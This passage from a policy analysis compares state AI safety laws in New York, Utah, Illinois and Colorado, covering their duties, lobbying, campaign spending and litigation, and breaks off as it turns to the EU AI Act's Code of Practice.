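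Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook" by removing a clause on distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The clause was aimed at companies such as China's DeepSeek, but it may have mattered less than the sources thought. The June bill counted a distilled model as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million in computing, but its duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total. They would not have applied to a company that distilled one model for $6 million and trained no other frontier models.

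A few changes made the act stricter. Its definition of catastrophic risk now covers threats to more than 50 people, down from 100, and models that evade their developer's control. The act also gives duties to smaller frontier developers, which the June bill left out, though these duties are unenforced.

### Where New York still goes further than California

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait until it is certain before reporting. The company's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk. Hochul's draft had asked how the company "approaches" them, and a court may find it easier to hold a company to a described practice than to an approach. A repeat violation can cost $3 million instead of $1 million, but that is less than 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company with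 more than $500 million in revenue.

The bigger differences concern supervision. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the new office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement must name the company's contacts and owners, including everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more if the company is privately held. The company must renew it at least every two years, and the office can fine the company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. California has no such requirement. The filing is only a paperwork condition for doing business, since the office cannot refuse a company for having a poor safety plan.

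Large developers also pay the office's running costs. Brookings estimated that California's thresholds cover five to eight companies, and if New York's cover about as many, that many would share the bill. This should make the office harder to defund than California's CalCompute, which has to wait for money in the state budget.

The office can also write its own rules. The New York State Senate's copy of the amendments suggests these might, for example, require information about what happened after an incident or create a duty to send frameworks to the office. This power would not let the office bring back the release ban. New York does less than California on whistleblowers.

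### Who wanted the bill changed

Trade groups first asked Governor Hochul to veto the bill. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, wrote to her for the trade association NetChoice five days after the bill passed, objecting to a patchwork of state rules and to liability that he thought fell on the wrong companies. Chamber of Progress also asked for a veto, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) identified the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator as backers of the campaign. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year.

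Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act. The AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include companies and universities, paid for advertisements against the act, according to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*.

Both sides also raised money for Hochul, who was running for re-election in 2026. Dayen, writing in The American Prospect, reported recent fundraisers by Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, and by the investor Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months. Bores also held one, which raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions.

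Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memo, writing that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The complaint is partly fair, because the bill left courts to interpret terms such as "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk". But the replacement mainly specifies which topics a company must write about, and it lets the company decide what level of safety is sufficient.

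SB 53 also changed Hochul's options. Transformer reported that insiders thought a veto unlikely, especially after California had acted, but feared that industry pressure would weaken the bill. The lighter California law may therefore have made New York more likely to pass a law, but less likely to pass a strict one. Bores said the outcome proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling", while one of Lapowsky's sources had warned that it would become one. New York's law goes no further than SB 53 on what developers must do to make their models safer, but it does go further on who supervises them and how fast they must report.

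Lapowsky noted that copying SB 53 would be largely redundant because SB 53 already bound the same companies, and reported that one source saw little difference between signing Hochul's first version and vetoing the bill. That view gives too little weight to having a second enforcer, since New York's attorney general could act on the same conduct if California's did not.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

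Bores was also running for Congress in the Democratic primary for Manhattan's 12th district, which made him a target for Leading the Future. The group is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. San Francisco Public Press describes a three-month campaign by the group to shape the RAISE Act, including donations to Hochul.

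An affiliate of the group released the first advertisement against Bores the same week as Hochul's redline, more than six months before the primary. It attacked him for a bill that "hands AI to state regulators". One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the super PAC had frightened Hochul. The timing is consistent with that, but the trade groups' lobbying and the governor's habit of rewriting bills could also explain the redline.

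By June 2026 the group had spent more than $7 million against Bores, the Associated Press reported in Newsday, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put the final figure at roughly $8 million. The group had barely started advertising when Hochul signed the act, so it almost certainly spent most of the money after the law had been softened. The $100 million that Bores said he faced, in a claim relayed by Fox News, was the amount the group had promised to spend on the midterms as a whole.

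Bores lost to a fellow assemblymember, Micah Lasher, on 23 June, by 35.0 percent to 39.1 percent in an early count. That figure comes from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a newsletter summary of reporting by The Verge. The newsletter also reports that groups with ties to Anthropic spent $19.3 million supporting Bores. If so, AI groups spent more than twice as much for him as against him. Lasher had help from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, which spent $10 million.

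The result is therefore poor evidence that AI money can remove a legislator who regulates the industry. The winner, Lasher, had himself co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 35 elections in which AI groups had spent money, with about $22 million from the industry's side and nearly $28 million from groups favouring safety rules. It concluded that the groups were getting very little in return.

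Bores warned that the spending would scare other legislators, but there is little sign of that so far, at least among those writing frontier AI laws. Illinois passed its audit requirement in May 2026, while the advertisements were running.

### Did softening the law reduce the opposition?

Part of the industry welcomed the rewrite. On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) thanked Hochul and described the alignment with California as a step towards fewer conflicting rules. Lapowsky's sources claimed that the group had preferred some of the original wording, so Hochul may have conceded more than the group had asked for.

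Leading the Future kept spending, as critics of light laws would have predicted. But its advertisements could no longer change the RAISE Act, because Hochul and the legislature had already agreed on its terms. They targeted Bores, the bill's author, and what he might do in Congress. Bores had also fought the softening, so the group had no reason to reward him. A fairer test would be a sponsor who chose a light bill from the start and then faced the same group.

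The federal government also kept opposing state AI laws after Hochul's plan to copy California became public. President Trump signed an order against them eight days before she signed the act.

### Preparing for January 2027

The amendments gave the Department of Financial Services nine months to set up the new office. The office still had no name in the spring of 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department must create a form for disclosure statements, an incident-reporting channel that the public can also use, and a secure way for companies to submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. It already supervises cybersecurity at banks and insurers, and Cooley calls it an active regulator, so it has a better start than an agency new to the work.

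Any further rules must go through public notice and comment. The core duties do not depend on those rules, because the statute itself specifies what frameworks and reports must contain. Large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file by 1 January to keep operating frontier models in the state.

The companies have had to publish frameworks under SB 53 since January 2026 and can largely reuse them, but they will have to report incidents within three days instead of 15. From January 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised incident figures and any changes to the law it recommends.

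## Two 2026 state bills: Utah's failed, Illinois's became law

While New York was finishing its rewrite of the RAISE Act, legislators in Utah and Illinois were also working from SB 53. In Utah, Republican Rep. Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286 in January 2026, combining SB 53's transparency duties with a plan to protect children from chatbots. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and the Utah House never voted on it. In Illinois, Democratic sponsors added a yearly independent audit, a requirement dropped from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they passed. Their bill, SB 315, passed the House unanimously in May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Illinois's bill was the stricter of the two, so lighter bills don't reliably do better.

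### What the two bills required

Both bills use SB 53's computing power and revenue thresholds. They let large developers write their own safety plans, require them to follow those plans, and cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The table compares the texts published by the Utah Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly.

| Subject | Utah HB 286 (not enacted) | Illinois SB 315 |
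|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Describes "in detail" how the company handles each risk | Describes how the company "approaches" each risk |
| Children | Separate plan for chatbots with at least 1 million monthly users that minors are likely to use | None |
| Outside checks | Company describes how it uses outside assessors | Yearly independent audit |
| Incident reports | 15 days, large developers only | 72 hours, all frontier developers |
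| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury, or shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, with a right to sue | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, with no new right to sue |
| Filing with the state | None | Yearly statement, and fees that cover the state's costs |
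| Start | May 2026 | January 2027; safety plans and audits in January 2028 |

HB 286 was therefore the lighter bill in only some respects. SB 315 has the audit, the shorter deadline and the yearly filing, but HB 286 defined an incident more broadly. Illinois copied California's definition, which the Hugging Face attack did not clearly meet. Under Utah's bill, losing control of the agents could have counted as an incident even without an injury, if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

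Utah's bill would also have given employees more protection than Illinois's law does. Someone who lost a job for reporting a danger could have sued for reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees. The company could have claimed its own legal costs if the suit had no reasonable basis. Employees in Illinois can sue only under the state's general whistleblower law.

The child protection plan would have applied to everyday products. A developer would have had to explain how it reduced the risk of its chatbot causing a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress. It would also have had to publish its risk assessments before putting a new model into the chatbot. SB 315 covers only catastrophic risk, not these harms.

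### How the Illinois audit works

The audit is still the largest difference between the two bills, because no other duty in either of them sends an outsider into the company to check its work. It has four steps:

1. The developer hires an independent auditor with experience in the safety of frontier models, for a fee that cannot depend on the result.
2. The auditor reads the company's unredacted documents and other material it reasonably needs, although the developer may insist that this happen on its premises and restrict note-taking.
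3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's framework section, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

The act doesn't clearly entitle officials to read the full report. They can ask the developer for access, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that California's November report suggested the state might replace.

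*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit relatively modest and warns that auditors cannot meaningfully check vague promises, such as a statement that a company "may" ask outside experts for advice. SB 53 may already give companies an incentive to write vague plans, and the audits could therefore add to it.

The Illinois act also delays the duty to publish a safety framework until 1 January 2028, though MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* mentions 2028 only for the audits. In 2027, Illinois will require developers to provide incident reports, transparency reports on new models and a disclosure statement, while California's law already requires them to have frameworks.

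### How HB 286 died

The committee that heard HB 286 recommended it 8–0 on 27 January, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On the House floor, Fiefia spoke about a teenager who had died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to "circle" the bill, which holds it on the calendar without a vote.

The House returned the bill to its rules committee on 3 March and three days later filed it with the bills that had not passed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says it died in the Senate, but the record kept by the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group that tracks state bills, shows no Senate action.

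Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the White House memo a few days before Snider's motion, but the Utah Legislature's record of actions on the bill shows the opposite order. The House circled the bill on 5 February and the memo is dated 12 February, so the memo cannot have caused the initial stall.

Private pressure might have led the House to set the bill aside. On 15 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had held several conversations with Fiefia over the previous two weeks, urging him not to move the bill forward. Those conversations could have begun just before or just after the House set the bill aside. Snider might also have had his own doubts, or the bill might have lacked votes.

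The memo's main effect may have been to keep the bill from being revived. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom HB 286. The House had about four weeks after the circling to revive the bill, but the White House's open opposition gave Republican leaders a reason to let the time run out. Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the subject.

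### What the White House objected to

In the one-sentence *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered unfixable and contrary to the administration's "AI Agenda". The office named no provision and gave no legal argument.

The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted this reason because David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia chips to China.

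Sacks's usual complaint that state laws create a patchwork also doesn't fit HB 286 well, because Fiefia had copied most of SB 53 and the bill allowed the state to accept equivalent federal incident reports. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* points out that Sacks had praised Governor Hochul for bringing New York's bill closer to SB 53. The child protection plan should not have been the problem either, because President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

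A source familiar with the talks told Axios that the administration had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and that one official had said that nothing Fiefia did could satisfy him. The account is anonymous and second-hand, but it matches the word "unfixable". If it is accurate, the White House objected to a state passing such a law at all, as critics of the light approach had predicted, and Fiefia could not have saved the bill by making it lighter.

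### How Illinois kept its audit

In April 2026, the two companies that later backed SB 315 were supporting different Illinois bills. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI favored a bill on liability for AI catastrophes, while Anthropic supported SB 3261, which combined a public safety and child protection plan with liability for serious harm to children. Rep. Daniel Didech, later the House sponsor of SB 315, had introduced HB 4705, which included child protection plans and third-party audits, according to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

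Illinois's SB 315 kept the audits but left out the child protection plans, one of the duties that had made Utah's bill broad. Both companies endorsed SB 315. MultiState partly credits the bill's passage to "a key voice in the debate" that suddenly changed its mind, and OpenAI seems the most likely candidate.

NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress still opposed the Illinois bill, calling its audits premature for much the same reasons that trade groups gave in California. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a committee that the state would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations". Didech replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

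Schweikert reports that the sponsors amended the bill to clarify who could act as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect company secrets. These changes answered concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the audits. Other amendments moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. California's legislature had made similar concessions on SB 1047 and SB 53 and still lost votes, but the Illinois sponsors had the support of the two leading developers.

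OpenAI had its own reason to help. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, describes a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws that together become a national standard. A press report that Encode reposted called this a backup plan for an industry whose push for a federal law had stalled. After the signing, OpenAI praised the audit requirement in an opinion piece in the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper. Lehane (2026) also wrote, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, that Illinois, California and New York were moving the country towards a common baseline.

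### Strictness, party, federal pressure and company support

Strictness explains little here. Illinois's SB 315, which included audits, passed almost without opposition, and the White House never said that any part of Utah's HB 286, which had no audits, was too strict. HB 286's child protection plan, which SB 315 lacked, also seems a weak explanation, because it was probably the most popular part of the bill. *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, the announcement of HB 286, claimed that 90 percent of Utah voters supported it. That figure comes from the bill's supporters, but the state's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, also defended states' right to protect children from chatbots after the memo arrived.

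The two outcomes match party control, since Republicans run Utah and Democrats run Illinois, but party control does not reflect legislators' opinions very well. Nobody on Utah's House committee voted against HB 286, and no Republican in the Illinois House voted against SB 315. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the law without criticising it. In March, 50 Republican state lawmakers from around the country wrote to Trump to object to the pressure on Utah and other states.

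Party control more likely matters because a Republican majority leader who advances a bill against the wishes of a Republican White House takes a risk that a Democratic leader in Illinois does not. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports a similar case in Florida, where the state Senate passed an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, but the House speaker refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view. This supports an explanation that combines party and federal pressure, but it cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require a Republican state that the White House left alone, or a Democratic state whose leaders had reason to fear it.

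The companies' support clearly helped in Illinois, since legislators could answer the trade groups by pointing to two developers that would have to pay for the audits. Whether it would have helped in Utah is less clear. The coverage of HB 286 by Axios, KUER and Utah Public Radio mentions no developer for or against it, and the favorable company statements that Model Republic quotes are about SB 53. Lehane's plan also depended on "a bunch of the big states", which gave OpenAI less reason to spend effort on Utah.

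The law firm Akerman offers a different reason for SB 315's success. It argues that Illinois avoided constitutional and political trouble by addressing only risks that hardly anyone thinks should go unregulated, and by relying on private experts for audits. That may explain why an audit bill could pass in Illinois, but not why Utah's HB 286 failed, because most of that bill was just as narrow.

### Fiefia's return and the limits of two cases

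Fiefia's fight with the White House over AI did not stop him from winning the Republican nomination for state senate. On 23 June he beat the incumbent, Dan McCay, by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, and by November he was senator-elect. The win does not show that voters chose him because of HB 286, since he had also written a well-known law on social media data and McCay had a record of his own.

Fiefia withdrew the bill but plans to bring it back in the 2027 session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He will sit in the Senate, but the House, where the bill stalled, would still have to pass it. Fiefia told the panel that Utah legislators were also considering mandatory audits. They were discussing how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors, and how to require audits without expanding government.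 Illinois's model might appeal to them on the second point because private firms do most of the work and developers pay the state's costs.

These two cases disprove the claim that light bills always pass and strict ones always fail, but the states differed in too many ways to tell how much an audit requirement reduces a bill's chances. Illinois also acted three months later, after OpenAI had settled on its state strategy. A lighter bill would probably have passed in Illinois too, given the margins, and a stricter one might have failed in Utah for the same reasons as HB 286.

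The comparison also covers only whether a bill becomes law. Illinois legislators have until January 2028 to delay or weaken the audits before any company has to undergo one, and a bill pending in Congress would bar states from imposing them.

Utah's 2027 session could provide better evidence, since the state and the sponsor would be the same and the bill might be stricter. Even then, the Hugging Face attack or a change of mind in the White House could explain a different result.

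## Colorado's AI Act, enacted strict and replaced before it applied

Colorado's AI Act addressed discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It did not regulate frontier models or catastrophic risk, and most of the businesses it covered probably only used AI that others had built. It is included here because it is the clearest American example of a state enacting a strict AI law and then undoing it. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024. The legislature then postponed it, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit. Two years after signing the act, Polis signed its replacement, which consists mostly of notice duties.

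### What the 2024 act required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It applied to developers, which build or substantially modify such systems, and deployers, which use them. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of unlawful discrimination based on traits such as race, age, sex or disability.

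For example, a Denver employer with 200 staff might buy software that ranks job applicants. The act would have worked as follows:

1. The vendor tells the employer what data it used to train the software, how it tested for bias and what it did to reduce it.
2. The employer adopts a risk management programme, which has to be reasonable in light of a recognised standard such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
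3. The employer assesses the software's impact, including any risk of discrimination, and repeats the assessment every year and within 90 days of a major modification.
4. It tells applicants about the software before the decision, and gives those it rejects its main reasons, a chance to correct their data and a way to appeal.
5. If it discovers that the software has discriminated, it notifies the attorney general within 90 days.

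Several provisions softened the act's requirement of reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and if a company had followed its procedures, the court would presume the company had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. Companies that found and fixed a violation through their own testing also had a defence if they followed a recognised risk framework. The act required no outside audit and banned no product. It was stricter than SB 53 because it set a standard of care, but less strict than SB 1047.

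The Act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and the impact assessments if they used the system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on the developer's impact assessment to consumers. They still had to use reasonable care and notify applicants.

### Signed with reservations, then postponed

Colorado's bill followed a Connecticut proposal. MultiState reports that a veto threat had essentially killed the Connecticut bill a day before Colorado legislators passed theirs, on the last day of their session. Colorado's bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

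Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 with a letter that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said "sounded more like a veto". Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill* reports that he supported the aim of preventing discrimination but complained of a "complex compliance regime" for every business that develops or deploys AI in Colorado. He asked legislators to improve the act significantly before its start date of 1 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) adds that he urged industry to use the time to "fine tune the provisions". Opponents therefore had nearly two years to seek changes, at the governor's invitation, before any company had to follow the law.

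Legislators could not agree on changes to the act, so in a 2025 special session they only postponed it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The new start date was 30 June 2026.

### The suits by xAI and the Justice Department

xAI sued in federal court on 9 April 2026. It argued that building an AI model is an "expressive act" that the First Amendment protects, and that the state would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It also claimed that the act was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado and violated equal protection.

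Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the federal government moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI regulation. The Justice Department argued that the act violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The act did exempt systems that widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

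On the same day, xAI and the state told the court that Attorney General Phil Weiser would not enforce the act against the company for the time being. *Updated AI regulation bill clears Colorado House and Senate* (Colorado Politics, 2026) describes the judge's order that followed as a 14-day pause that both sides had accepted. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls it a temporary restraining order, which sounds more like a defeat for the state than it was. The legislature replaced the act before any court had ruled on xAI's constitutional claims.

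### The old and new duties compared

Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The table compares the old and new texts, taking the new one from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 replacement | Result |
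|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None | Lost |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | None | Lost |
| Impact assessments | Yearly, and after major modifications | None | Lost |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None | Lost |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI system | Required unless obvious | None | Lost |
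| Developer's information for deployers | Uses, data, limits, bias testing | Uses, data, limits, instructions | Kept without bias testing |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough | Weakened |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, role of the AI, data used | Role of the AI within 30 days, data on request | Weakened |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes | Kept |
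| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | By a trained person who can overrule the system, if commercially reasonable | Changed |
| Fault in discrimination suits | No rule | Developer and deployer share it according to fault | New |

The replacement removed every duty to look for discrimination before it happens. It mainly keeps transparency duties and individual rights that were already in the 2024 act. This is good evidence for supporters of light laws, because the same legislature dropped the substantive duties and kept most of the disclosure duties. But as of early December 2026, the surviving duties had not yet applied to anyone either.

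The new notices may not help people much to prove discrimination. A rejected applicant will learn that software played a role in the decision, but not whether the software rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. The 2024 act would have required the employer to check for that.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state did not retreat, because the law now focuses on the outcomes of AI systems rather than the technology. This argument has some merit, since the state's discrimination laws still apply to decisions that AI influences, and contracts can no longer shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto its business partner. The definition of human review is also stricter, as the reviewer may not simply accept the system's output. But existing law already banned discrimination in 2024, and the act's main addition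 was a duty to prevent it.

According to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), the new law has no exemption for small businesses, but the old exemption mostly covered duties that no longer exist. Small deployers already had to give notice under the 2024 act, so their main new duty is to keep records for three years.

Each violation can cost a company up to $20,000, but until 2030 the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix any problem he considers fixable, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one full-time employee. New York's frontier AI office, by contrast, can charge large developers for its running costs.

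The replacement does not repeal the old text until 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the 2024 duties were in force for the second half of 2026. Weiser said he would not enforce them that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026), and nobody else had the power to. New York's strict text was also law, for a shorter time.

### What civil rights and consumer groups said

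The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists who testified at the Senate hearing on 5 May. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, the Community Economic Defense Project and the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative supported the replacement. Consumer Reports, the research institute Data & Society, the legal nonprofit Towards Justice, the Women's Foundation of Colorado and two labour groups asked for amendments. Nobody on the list opposed the bill outright.

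The summary does not include their reasons. Trade groups such as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce also asked for amendments, probably in the opposite direction. Assistant Majority Leader Jennifer Bacon, a sponsor, said people on both sides thought the bill should have gone further but called it "the result of consensus". Groups that supported it may have preferred modest rights that would take effect to stronger ones that the state kept postponing. Their support does not show that they thought the 2024 duties were unnecessary.

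### Why the 2024 act fell

The act seems to have been replaced mainly because it covered so many businesses. In its letter against the bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said nearly a quarter of U.S. small businesses already used AI. AFSA, which represents consumer lenders, joined other groups in a letter pressing for further discussion of the act (AFSA 2024). Groups outside the technology industry, including associations of hospitals and school executives, testified for the replacement at the 2026 hearing. Legislators have employers, hospitals and schools in their districts, but few have a company that trains frontier models.

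Governor Polis's reluctance made the act easier to undo. He accepted that it would need corrections and later came to support a federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law*. Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the act and its replacement, told CBS News that the original was "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Colorado politicians also worried about companies leaving. Palantir had announced in February 2026 that it would move its headquarters from Denver to Miami, although that does not show that the AI Act caused the move.

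The suits came too late to have caused the 2025 delay or the earlier attempts at amendment. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) traces the replacement to several years of negotiation, and the approaching start date would have forced a decision even without the suits. The suits could still have affected the replacement's content, since dropping the duty to prevent discrimination removed the main target of the Justice Department's equal protection claim.

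Federal pressure is harder to separate from the lawsuit, because the Justice Department intervened as part of a wider campaign that included a federal task force against state AI laws and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). But Polis already believed that states should leave AI to Congress.

Vote margins widened as the law became lighter, which did not happen in California. But the comparison overstates support for the lighter text, because voting against the 2026 bill in effect meant voting to keep the stricter act. Republicans who had opposed the act in 2024 therefore had good reason to support its replacement.

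After its governor's veto threat stopped a strict bill in 2024, Connecticut passed a disclosure law whose first duties applied from 1 October 2026, including a requirement that employers disclose whether AI contributed to certain layoffs, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Colorado passed its strict law earlier, but its residents will get their new rights three months after Connecticut's first duties began.

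xAI could still challenge the lighter law. Weiser scheduled a hearing on the rules for 26 October and must adopt them by 1 January 2027. Under the agreement in the lawsuit, xAI has 28 days after the state finishes the rules to ask for an injunction, even though the rules now implement a different law. xAI's compelled-speech claim could apply to the new disclosures, though it would be weaker against factual notices than against a duty to change a model.

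### Would a strict frontier law face the same opponents?

Hospitals, landlords and local employers made the coalition against Colorado's act unusually broad. A law that covered only five to eight frontier developers would not apply to them. Illinois enacted yearly audits for frontier developers, with little opposition in its legislature, less than two months after Colorado dropped its impact assessments. Strictness doesn't explain why the two laws fared differently, since an outside audit is at least as intrusive as a company's own assessment.

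A strict AI law with a narrow scope can still face opposition from the national technology lobby. The U.S. Chamber opposed both Colorado's act and SB 1047, and even startups that SB 1047 exempted campaigned against it. The American Innovators Network, which had fought AI regulation in New York, also testified in Colorado. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite its narrow scope, so a strict frontier law would still need a governor willing to sign it.

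Some of the legal arguments would also apply to frontier laws. xAI, which develops frontier models, could argue that a release ban or a required safeguard restricts expression, or that a phrase such as "unreasonable risk" is too vague. The Justice Department's equal protection claim would not apply, because frontier laws don't require companies to treat any group differently.

A frontier law would also lack some of the act's supporters. People with disabilities, patients and job applicants can point to decisions that affect them personally, and groups representing them took part in the talks that kept the notice and review rights. Few voters will ever know whether a safety framework protected them, so support for a frontier law may depend more on public alarm. That alarm rose sharply after the Hugging Face attack but may not last.

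## The EU Code of Practice and the delayed parts of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers both fields that the American laws treat separately. It regulates the most capable AI models, as California does, and AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, as Colorado tried to do. The duties on models took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties on hiring, lending and similar uses until December 2027 or later. The duties on models kept to their schedule even though they are not light. The Code of Practice, which describes how companies can meet them, goes well beyond any American transparency law.

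### How the Act and the Code fit together

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, though its parts apply from different dates. It bans a few uses of AI and sets safety rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots.

Every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. These extra duties start at the Act's computing threshold, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide have models above it.

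The Act states these duties only in general terms, and the Code fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Ten of its 12 commitments make up the chapter on safety and security, which concerns only models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says that following its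 safety chapter is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* correctly stresses that the Code creates no binding duties of its own, but this makes the Code sound weaker than it is. A company that leaves the Code still owes the duties that the Code explains, and the Commission will probably compare whatever the company does instead with the Code.

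### Where the Code goes further than American laws

The most important difference concerns the decision to release a model. Under the safety chapter, a company works through four steps:

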